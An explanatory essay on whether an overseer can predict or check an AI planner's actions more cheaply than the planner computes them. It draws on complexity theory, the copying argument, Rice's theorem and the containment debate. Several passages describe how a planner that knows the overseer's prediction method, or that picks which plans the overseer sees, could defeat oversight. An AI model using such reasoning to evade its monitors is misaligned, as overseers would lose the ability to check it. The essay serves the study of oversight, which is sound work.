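# Can an overseer predict or check an agent's plans more cheaply than the agent makes them?

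## What the overseer might want to know, and how its cost is measured

Automated planning is the branch of computer science that studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The agent that does the searching, human or machine, is the planner. Often there is also an overseer, someone else with a stake in the result, such as an engineer who must approve a robot's route or a company that lets an AI system spend its money. The overseer usually has less computing power or skill than the planner, so it cannot simply repeat the search. Whether it would need to repeat the search depends on which questions it wants answered. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a way to compare how hard those questions are to answer.

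The Towers of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the differences between them. Three disks are stacked on the left-hand of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. A robot arm can move the top disk from any peg to another, but never onto a smaller disk, and it must get the whole stack to the right-hand peg. A plan is a sequence of moves that does this. The shortest plan has seven moves for three disks, and $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks.

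Suppose the overseer receives the arm controller's plan before the arm moves. The overseer can work through the plan on paper, confirming at each move that the disk has no other disk on top of it and isn't placed on a smaller one, and then check where the tower ends up. This is called plan checking, though the planning literature also uses "verification" or "validation". It takes seven small steps and no search, and the overseer doesn't need to understand how the controller found the plan.

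An overseer that doesn't have the plan might still want to predict which disk the arm will move fourth. This is called action prediction. If the arm follows the shortest solution, the overseer can find the disk by writing the move number in binary, counting the zeros at the end, and adding one. Four is 100 in binary, so the arm moves disk 3, the largest. The same rule gives the millionth move of a twenty-disk puzzle (disk 7) without working out the 999,999 moves before it. The rule fails if the arm may take any route that eventually solves the puzzle, but the overseer can still predict that the tower will end up on the right-hand peg. Predicting the result without knowing the moves is called outcome prediction.

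Sometimes the overseer doesn't know the agent's goal. Suppose the overseer knows only that the arm is moving the tower to the middle or the right-hand peg, and sees it put the smallest disk on the right-hand peg. With three disks, the shortest solution starts by moving the smallest disk to the destination peg, so this move indicates that the goal is the right-hand peg. With four disks, the shortest solution starts by moving that disk to the other peg, so the same move indicates the middle peg. If the arm plans poorly, one move reveals very little about its goal. Inferring a goal or the rest of a plan from the actions so far is called plan recognition, and it always requires some assumption about how well the agent plans.

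Suppose the gripper slips on one lift in ten, leaving the disk where it was. A fixed list of moves no longer works, because the second move is illegal if the first one failed. The arm needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the overseer may want to know how well the policy will do. Under the policy "try again until it works", the arm needs $7/0.9$ lifts on average, about 7.8, and its chance of finishing without a slip is $0.9^7$, or about 48%. Working this out, which is called policy evaluation, is easy here because a slip always leads back to the same position. If a slip could send the disk to any peg, the possible histories would multiply with every move, and the overseer would need a way to weigh them all.

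Complexity theory measures how the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the input, and three disks are too few to show that growth. If the number of steps grows polynomially, for example as $n^3$, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. If it grows exponentially, for example as $2^n$, adding a single item doubles the work. A description of the 64-disk puzzle fits on one line, while its shortest plan has about 18 billion billion moves. Checking that plan is therefore fast if the plan counts as the input, but impractically slow if only the description does.

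### Five classes of problems

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes. P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. "Does this list of moves solve this puzzle?" is in P, as long as the list counts as part of the input.

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, which is extra data of polynomial length that lets someone confirm the answer in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a correct list can confirm it by checking 44,850 pairs.

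In a coNP problem, the no-answers have certificates. One example is deciding whether the claim "no 300 users in this network are all friends" is true. A single such group refutes the claim, but nobody knows of a short piece of data that would confirm it for every network where it is true. Claims of safety often have this form. One bad sequence is enough to refute "no sequence of fifty commands makes the arm drop a disk", but proving it may take something close to a full search, as far as anyone knows.

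A question is in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) if it comes down to whether more than half of a very large set of possibilities pass an easy test. For example, suppose an arm's run depends on a hundred coin flips, anyone can replay the run for a given sequence of flips, and the overseer wants to know whether the arm succeeds on more than half of the $2^{100}$ sequences. A few thousand sampled runs will show this if the true share is 70%, but sampling is useless if the share is one half plus a single sequence, and cases like that make the class hard.

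PSPACE limits memory but not time. For example, a program can work out whether the first player can force a win in a two-player game that ends after $n$ turns by checking the lines of play one at a time. It keeps only the current line and a few notes on it, so its memory stays small while its running time grows exponentially. Helmert and Röger (2023) show in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel, that planning is also in PSPACE and is one of its hardest problems.

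A problem is called complete for a class, meaning that it is one of the hardest in the class, if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete problem therefore gives a fast method for every problem in the class. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The formula is a string of clauses joined by AND, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Finding groups of mutual friends, colouring a map with three colours and planning a salesman's shortest tour all translate into 3-SAT and back. According to Computational Complexity, so do tens of thousands of other problems.

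P lies inside both NP and coNP, these two lie inside PP, and PP lies inside PSPACE. These inclusions have all been proved. For example, PP lies inside PSPACE because a program with little memory can go through the possibilities one at a time and keep a count. Most researchers believe that each larger class contains problems the smaller one doesn't, and that NP and coNP differ. As far as is publicly known, nobody has proved any of these beliefs, not even that P is smaller than PSPACE.

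### Worst case, typical case and preparation

These classes describe the hardest inputs of each size, which can be a poor guide to the inputs people meet. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, but a child can learn the recipe for the Towers of Hanoi, which is a planning problem. Small changes to a problem can also greatly change its difficulty. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) points out that satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time when each clause has at most two variables, but is NP-complete when clauses can have three (3-SAT). An algorithm from 1985 solves 3-SAT in about $1.618^n$ steps, compared with $2^n$ for exhaustive search. With a hundred variables, it takes over a billion times fewer steps, though the number of steps still grows exponentially.

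Problems can be harder or easier in practice than theory suggests. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P might differ from NP while existing solvers and neural networks handle the problems that people care about. For an overseer, it also matters who picks the inputs. The computation a typical problem takes is a reasonable guide when the problems come from a warehouse or a timetable. It is a worse guide when the planner has some influence over which plans the overseer sees and would rather the overseer did not understand them.

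Work done in advance can also make later questions faster to answer. Given a map with $n$ towns and the length of every direct road, an algorithm can find the shortest distance between every pair of towns in about $n^3$ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) discusses this as the all-pairs shortest paths problem. After that, each question about a distance takes one lookup. An overseer could do the same for the robot arm and store the best move for every position. With three disks the table would need only 27 entries, one for each legal position, but with twenty disks it would need about 3.5 billion. More generally, Helmert and Röger note that standard search methods take time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of variables that describe them.

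A claim that prediction saves compute should state the number of predictions. Suppose preparation takes $C$ units of compute, each later answer takes $c$, and a fresh run of the planner's search takes $s$, with $c$ smaller than $s$. Answering $q$ questions then takes $C + qc$ instead of $qs$, so the overseer saves compute once $q$ exceeds $C/(s - c)$. Training a model to imitate a planner follows this pattern, with training as the preparation. The saving lasts only while the planner and its surroundings stay close to what the overseer prepared for.

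### Which of the assumptions are proved

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, 55 years after computer scientists first posed it. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two differ. They have respectable reasons but no proof. Computational Complexity lists two reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give us one for every problem in NP.

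A related, stronger belief has just turned out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. This would have ruled out polynomial algorithms and many slower ones. In October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent, divided by $n$, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The method also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also wrote their proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a separate, elementary proof of 18 pages, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation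 of ETH* (2026).

Although the exponent shrinks, no formula that fits into any computer became easier to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's bound is of the order of $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is about $0.97n$ for a formula with a million variables, which is hardly better than exhaustive search, and still $0.66n$ at $2^{100}$ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm attaining the stated bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. He also reports that a simpler version in the main text is exhaustive search below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The only figure for Anthropic's algorithm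 comes from a news report, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), which puts the crossover above $10^{10000}$ variables.

The result doesn't make the rest of NP easy either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Both can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation increases the number of variables. If a problem with $n$ items becomes a formula with $n^2$ variables, an algorithm with an exponent slightly smaller than $n^2$ is still slower than existing ones with an exponent of $n$. The result does undermine the many published results that assumed the hypothesis. One of them was that finding $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people takes essentially the $n^{k}$ steps of the obvious method. These results may well be true, but they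 can no longer be derived from the hypothesis.

A result in the other direction came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This is Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the 1970s that no fast method can compute the permanent of a square table of numbers using only additions and multiplications. The permanent is found by taking every way of picking one entry from each row and column, multiplying the picked entries, and adding up the products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes a fast method possible. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an $n \times n$ table takes at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, which is more than any polynomial and less than an exponential. The theorem is relevant to the overseer because exact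 policy evaluation also involves summing over exponentially many cases, which makes it slow. But the theorem covers only methods that add and multiply, and an ordinary program can do more than that.

Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP was 97% before October, fell to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. A day later, OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication cannot be done in close to $n^2$ steps surprised him more. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, writing on 3 December, also believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

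An overseer can trust some claims about the difficulty of planning more than others. "Planning is PSPACE-complete" is a theorem about translations between problems, so no future algorithm can overturn it. "Planning is intractable" also relies on a conjecture, which is why Helmert and Röger state that there is no polynomial planning algorithm unless P = PSPACE. The same distinction applies to every comparison between the overseer's work and the planner's. If predicting an agent is also PSPACE-complete, then prediction and planning are equally hard up to a polynomial factor, and this holds without any conjecture. A claim that checking takes less computation than planning is only half proved. Someone can exhibit a fast checker, but it has not yet been proved that no equally fast planner exists, though people believe this on good evidence.

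## Arguments that a better planner cannot be predicted

Action prediction looks more like planning than the overseer's other tasks do, and a short argument suggests that it can't be any easier than planning. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making the predicted moves. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named our uncertainty about a better planner's moves "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had once submitted a story about greater-than-human intelligence, and the editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee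 its moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

### What the copying argument proves

The argument is a reduction that turns a method for predicting the program into a method for playing as well as it does. Let $\pi$ be the program's policy, so that $\pi(s)$ is its move in position $s$, and suppose a predictor can compute $\pi(s)$ for every position in at most $p$ steps. A new player can run the predictor on each turn and make the predicted move. This player makes the same moves as the original program, so it gets the same results against every opponent, using at most $p$ steps per move. Let $m$ be the smallest number of steps per move with which any program can get results that good. The new player is one such program, so $p$ is at least $m$.

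Exact prediction in all positions therefore takes at least $m$, the least computation needed to play at that level, but it may take less than $t$, the computation the original program uses. An overseer with a copy of the program can always predict it by running it, so the most efficient predictor uses between $m$ and $t$. If the program wastes no computation, $m$ equals $t$ and prediction saves nothing, but if it wastes a lot, prediction may take far less computation than running it. For example, if the robot arm's controller solves the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi by searching through every legal position, the overseer can still use the binary rule to predict each move with almost no computation. This is consistent with the copying argument, because an overseer who knows the binary rule can also solve the puzzle.

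The comparison has to count preparation the same way on both sides. A chess network that picks its moves without search uses little computation per move only because it was trained beforehand. If the program chooses at random, the argument applies to a predictor that gives the exact probability of each move, since the new player can draw its moves from those probabilities.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where no machine can outplay a person who knows the basic strategies. In a comment under the article, a reader objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but it is consistent with the reduction, because the same person could also play as well as Deep Blue if an opponent were willing to wait. The weaker player is limited here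 by time, and an overseer can relax that limit by getting a faster computer.

Being hard to predict is weak evidence that an agent is a better planner. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a program that is less competent than a person overall may still be hard to predict because it searches a part of the search space that people handle badly.

Much of what an overseer might want, such as partial prediction, falls outside the argument. An overseer who predicts each move with 90% accuracy has about a 1.5% chance of predicting a whole forty-move game correctly, if the errors are independent. The four or so errors may come at the moves that decide the game, so a player who copied the predictions could play poorly. The argument therefore sets no minimum on the effort needed to be right most of the time, which is enough for some purposes, such as guessing where a delivery robot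 will be in a minute.

These arguments also don't rule out predicting outcomes. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move but could be confident that it would beat most people. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's next move. On any single turn, you expect the same from both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can predict the result against Deep Blue because you know what it is trying to do and how good it is at doing it. You couldn't have worked out the result from your move predictions.

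A broad forecast such as "Deep Blue will win" takes little computation because it is almost always true, but predicting the exact outcome from every position is nearly as hard as playing. Suppose a predictor could tell, for every position, how the game would end if Deep Blue took over from there against a particular opponent. A beginner facing that opponent could look up the predicted result of each legal move and pick the best. The beginner would then do at least as well as Deep Blue, using one prediction per legal move.

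The copying argument doesn't apply to checking plans, since an overseer who checks a plan already has the moves. But the overseer may still lack the knowledge to judge whether the plan would work. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They could follow every line of the drawing and still not see that it would work, because they don't know the physics, and more computing time would not help them much.

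### Computations with no shortcut

The copying argument leaves open the possibility that every planner might have a shortcut like the binary rule. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, rules this out for computation in general. For any reasonable time limit $T(n)$, there are yes-or-no questions that some program answers within $T(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, but that no program answers faster by more than roughly a factor of $\log T(n)$. The theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

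Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the proof to predicting decisions. Lloyd numbers all the programs that answer yes or no, stops each one after $T$ steps, and counts any program that hasn't answered by then as answering no. A general predictor is a program that can find the answer of any program on any input. Suppose it always does so within $T$ steps. Then we can write a program that takes an input $k$, uses the predictor to find what program $k$ answers on input $k$, and gives the opposite answer. This program also finishes in about $T$ steps, so it is one of the numbered programs, say program $g$. On input $g$ it has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Hence the predictor sometimes needs more than $T$ steps.

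Lloyd's proof shows that a predictor built to handle every program must be slow on some of them. Lloyd also concludes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, but the proof doesn't establish anything about the average. It also leaves open whether a given planner is one of the slow cases. For one planner and a limited set of situations, a stored table of the planner's decisions can give the answer at once. The theorem also counts steps, not time, and an overseer with faster hardware can take the same number of steps in less time. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain runs and announces the decision first.

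Stephen Wolfram makes the stronger claim that, for many systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. Astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without following its molecules, but Wolfram suspects that human decisions allow no such simplification. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) reviews attempts to make this idea precise. Under one definition, a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient program for $f(n)$ essentially has to compute $f(1), \ldots, f(n-1)$ on the way, but it is unclear how many functions meet this definition. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, except for programs with obvious inefficiencies that a predictor can skip, a universal computer can reproduce the output of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation. They could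 not settle the conjecture. Some computations have no shortcut, but nobody has shown that planners of practical interest are typically among them.

### Questions that no general test can answer

An overseer may care less about the next action than about whether the agent will ever do something harmful. No algorithm can answer some questions of this kind, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953, proving that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An algorithm can easily decide, for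 example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to an AI system far more capable than any human. Suppose a procedure Harm($R$, $D$) could always tell whether program $R$ harms people when it runs on data $D$. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one could write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To extend this result to superintelligence, they assume that such a system can run any program and that the state of the world can supply any input. They conclude that nobody can compute a containment strategy that blocks the system whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise.

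The mathematics in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is right, but the title overstates the result. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the main objection, which is that Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that must work for every program, whereas engineers study particular programs. Anyone can see what a program does if it prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to analyse, and they can design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

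Alfonseca and colleagues also require the containment strategy never to approve a harmful program or refuse a harmless one. An overseer that may refuse harmless programs can easily avoid the problem by approving only those that come with a proof of safety, but it will then turn away useful programs that lack one. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero, and that people use smartphones every day without any formal guarantee.

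One of their examples now supports the critics. A busy beaver is a machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of states. In 2021 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had managed to prove would run forever. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although no algorithm can do the same for every number of states.

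Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building only agents that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation per input. If the input has $L$ bits, an overseer could in principle test all $2^L$ inputs, which makes alignment decidable but far too slow to check in practice. Running the network in a loop, as AI agents do, can remove the guarantee of halting, and a hard limit on the number of rounds restores it. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes the question decidable only for one fixed system at a time. No algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, and the same problem applies to any second AI system general enough to supervise the first. These results, too, are about whole classes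 of systems, so a developer could still allow only rewrites that come with a proof that the property will survive, at some loss of generality.

Checking actions one at a time is a more practical way around Rice's theorem. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent always follows a given set of rules. But the proof does not rule out a "governor", a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that break the rules. A governor works only if the rules are decidable, and an action that follows them can still turn out badly in the physical world.

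Rice's theorem applies equally to programs that plan well, plan badly or don't plan at all, so it can't explain why a better planner would be harder to oversee than a worse one.

### Agents that react to being predicted

So far the agent has ignored the overseer. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers an agent who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it chooses. The agent also knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the agent will choose option $a$. The agent can work this out too and choose something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Reversing the prediction before settling on it doesn't help, because the agent can work out the reversal too. Scriven adds that such an agent could be a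 computer, and that the motive would be simple to program.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, which includes working through the agent's calculations about the predictor. The agent, in turn, has to reproduce the predictor's calculations. If each must simulate the other step by step and also take a few steps of its own, the predictor needs more steps than the agent and the agent needs more steps than the predictor, so they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction comes true, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

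Lewis and Richardson accept a weaker conclusion, that for any given predictor there could be an agent that defeats it, and for any given agent there could be a predictor that succeeds. Scriven wanted a single agent that no possible predictor could predict. Unlimited time to calculate before choosing would not make an agent unpredictable in this way, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop.

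Lloyd's table has the same structure. The program that runs the predictor on itself and gives the opposite answer is Scriven's agent in mathematical form, and it defeats the prediction only if it has time to run the predictor. This is a problem for an overseer with less computing power than the planner, because a prediction method that needs little computation is also easy for the planner to reproduce if the planner knows the method and the data. The overseer can avoid this by keeping some of the data secret, or by overseeing planners that have no reason to act on its predictions.

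### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

More computing power would settle the contest between Scriven's agent and its predictor, but there are games it cannot settle. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) starts with matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose heads with probability one half. Nobody can predict any individual move, but each player knows the other's probabilities.

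Now the players bet treats instead of a dollar. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these treats. They play once a day, and for now neither thinks beyond the current day's game.

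Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. A predicts tails and plays tails to match it. But if B is good at predicting A, B expects tails from A and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. At least one player's prediction is wrong whenever the predictions lead both players to a definite choice. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

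A rational player randomises only when two options are exactly equally good. Say that B, after those ten days, expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}),$$

where $u$ measures how much B likes each result. If B's tastes come from a continuous range of possibilities, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. On any given day there are only finitely many possible histories of play, and so only finitely many forecasts that B's learning rule could produce. Each one gives an equation of this kind, and the chance that B's tastes satisfy any of them is still zero. So on every day, at least one player predicts badly.

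A better learning rule doesn't help, because any rule forecasts from the history of play and has no access to the opponent's private tastes. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and who might therefore test each other or set up long patterns of play.

Their theorem applies to any finite two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action some positive probability. Before play begins, a random amount between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$ is permanently added to each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff sees the result. The players are perfectly rational, may have any discount factor below one, and learn only from observed actions. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of their next-day forecasts goes to zero.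 If $\lambda$ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles close to equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. If both players do learn, there must be a run of $m$ days on which both forecasts are very likely to be accurate. Each player can secure at least $-\lambda/2$ by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs nearly cancel, so neither can expect more than a small multiple of $\lambda$. If one player were almost certain to choose a particular action, the other would foresee it and expect to win much more than that. Both must therefore randomise on all $m$ days, which requires each to be indifferent between, for example, playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout. But for large $m$ the difference in value between the two rises steadily with one component of the player's payoffs, so it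 is zero for at most one value of that component, and a random draw has zero probability of producing that value.

The theorem assumes perfect rationality, so it doesn't cover a player who tosses a coin whenever two options are nearly equally good. It also concerns predictions by the players, and Foster and Young note that an outside observer may see quite regular averages. For instance, if each player responds to how often the opponent has made each choice in the past, the long-run share of heads in games like matching pennies approaches the equilibrium value. In the version where players ignore the future, an observer who knew both players' preferences and learning rules could work out every move, because neither player ever randomises.

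An earlier result seems to point the other way. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the opponent might use over the whole series of games, and updates them as the games are played. If the opponent's real strategy started with a positive probability, however small, the forecasts become accurate with probability one.

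John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young illustrate his point with two players who each believe that the other tosses a coin with an unknown bias every day. A player with this belief almost always finds one option strictly better and plays it for certain, heads on some days and tails on others. So neither player is tossing a coin, and each uses a strategy that the other never considered possible. Nachbar found it difficult to identify any plausible family of beliefs for such games that also contains the players' best responses to those beliefs.

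Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is consistent with Foster and Young's result, because in the games Foster and Young describe, the two players' beliefs almost never both contain the grain of truth the theorem requires. Prediction is easier when the payoffs are known, as with the one-dollar prize, or when neither player gains from surprising the other. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, traces the difficulty to a feedback loop in which A's attempts to learn about B affect how A behaves, and B sees this and changes its own behaviour. An overseer is outside this loop if the agent can't see the overseer's reactions or has no reason to care about them.

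### Cost and strategy as separate causes

A planner can thus be unpredictable for two unrelated reasons, which call for different remedies. Deep Blue is hard to predict because its computation is long. A faster computer, a shortcut or a stored table helps, and keeping the prediction secret makes no difference. A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies needs almost no computation, yet no computer can predict the next move correctly more than half the time. According to the copying argument, anyone who can predict a good player's moves can play as well as that player. The converse doesn't hold, because anyone can play as well as the coin tosser by tossing another coin, without being able to predict the coin tosser's moves.

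Scriven gives a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union will attack either New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defences can protect only one of them, with a 75% chance of success if they are in the right place. If the attacker chooses at random, the defence works 37.5% of the time. With five possible targets, this falls to 15%. Faster American computers would change neither figure. Knowing the list of targets would still be valuable, and Scriven thought that psychologists, too, would learn more from knowing a person's range of options than from looking for exact laws of choice. An overseer can similarly use a list of the actions open to an agent, by checking that all of them are acceptable.

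## Theorems on finding, checking and improving plans

The copying argument applies to programs of every kind. Planning researchers have proved more specific results by fixing what counts as a planning problem, usually in a notation called STRIPS, after the Stanford Research Institute system for which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson devised it in 1971. A STRIPS problem consists of a finite set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and the goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false. Taking $a$ in state $s$ leads to the state

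$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

In the Towers of Hanoi, two of the facts are "disk 1 is on disk 2" and "nothing is on disk 1". Moving disk 1 from disk 2 to the right-hand peg requires that disk 1 is on disk 2 and that nothing is on disk 1 or the peg. The action deletes "disk 1 is on disk 2" and "nothing is on the right-hand peg", and adds "disk 1 is on the right-hand peg" and "nothing is on disk 2". With 20 disks, this encoding has 273 facts and 3,540 actions.

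The overseer checks a plan by going through it from the starting state, testing each action's preconditions and updating the facts, and then looking for the goal facts in the final state. With $L$ actions and $F$ facts, this takes at most about $L \times F$ steps, so it is polynomial in the combined size of the problem and the plan. The check covers only the listed facts, so a plan that hurts someone can still pass if no fact records whether a person is standing under the arm.

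The check is also fast only because a STRIPS action has simple effects. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) considers planning languages in which working out the effect of one action can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Planning in these languages is still PSPACE-complete, as in STRIPS, but checking even a one-step plan can be as hard as planning. An overseer may face the same difficulty in checking a three-step plan whose second step is "run this program".

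### Deciding whether a plan exists

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The first half of the proof shows that a program with little memory can decide this.

With $F$ facts there are $2^F$ states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than $2^F$ actions. A program can check whether at most $N$ actions lead from state $A$ to state $B$ by trying every state $M$ as a halfway point, then repeating the check from $A$ to $M$ and from $M$ to $B$ with half as many actions each. After about $F$ halvings only single actions are left. The program stores only a few states of $F$ bits each per halving, so its memory grows as $F^2$. For the 20-disk puzzle this is tens of kilobytes, although the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe.

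For the other half, Bylander translates Turing machines into planning problems. A Turing machine is a simplified computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. A rule might be "in state $q$, if the cell contains $x$, write $y$, move right and switch to state $q'$". Every problem in PSPACE has a machine that solves it with a polynomial number of cells. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*, give a short version of the translation. The facts record the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol in each cell. Each combination of a rule and a cell has its own action. For the rule above and cell 7, the preconditions are that the machine is in state $q$, the head is at cell 7 and cell 7 contains $x$. The action deletes these three facts and adds the facts that the machine is in state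 $q'$, the head is at cell 8 and cell 7 contains $y$.

The starting state describes the machine's input, and the goal is for the machine to reach its accepting state, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. The translation is polynomial in size. For example, a machine with 50 rules and 1,000 cells needs only about 50,000 actions.

Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) point out in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* that the agent in these problems has at most one possible action in each state it can reach, and that this action is easy to find. An overseer can therefore predict the next action with almost no work, but predicting whether the agent will ever reach the goal is PSPACE-complete. Deep Blue's programmers were in the opposite position, since they could foresee that it would win but not which moves it would make.

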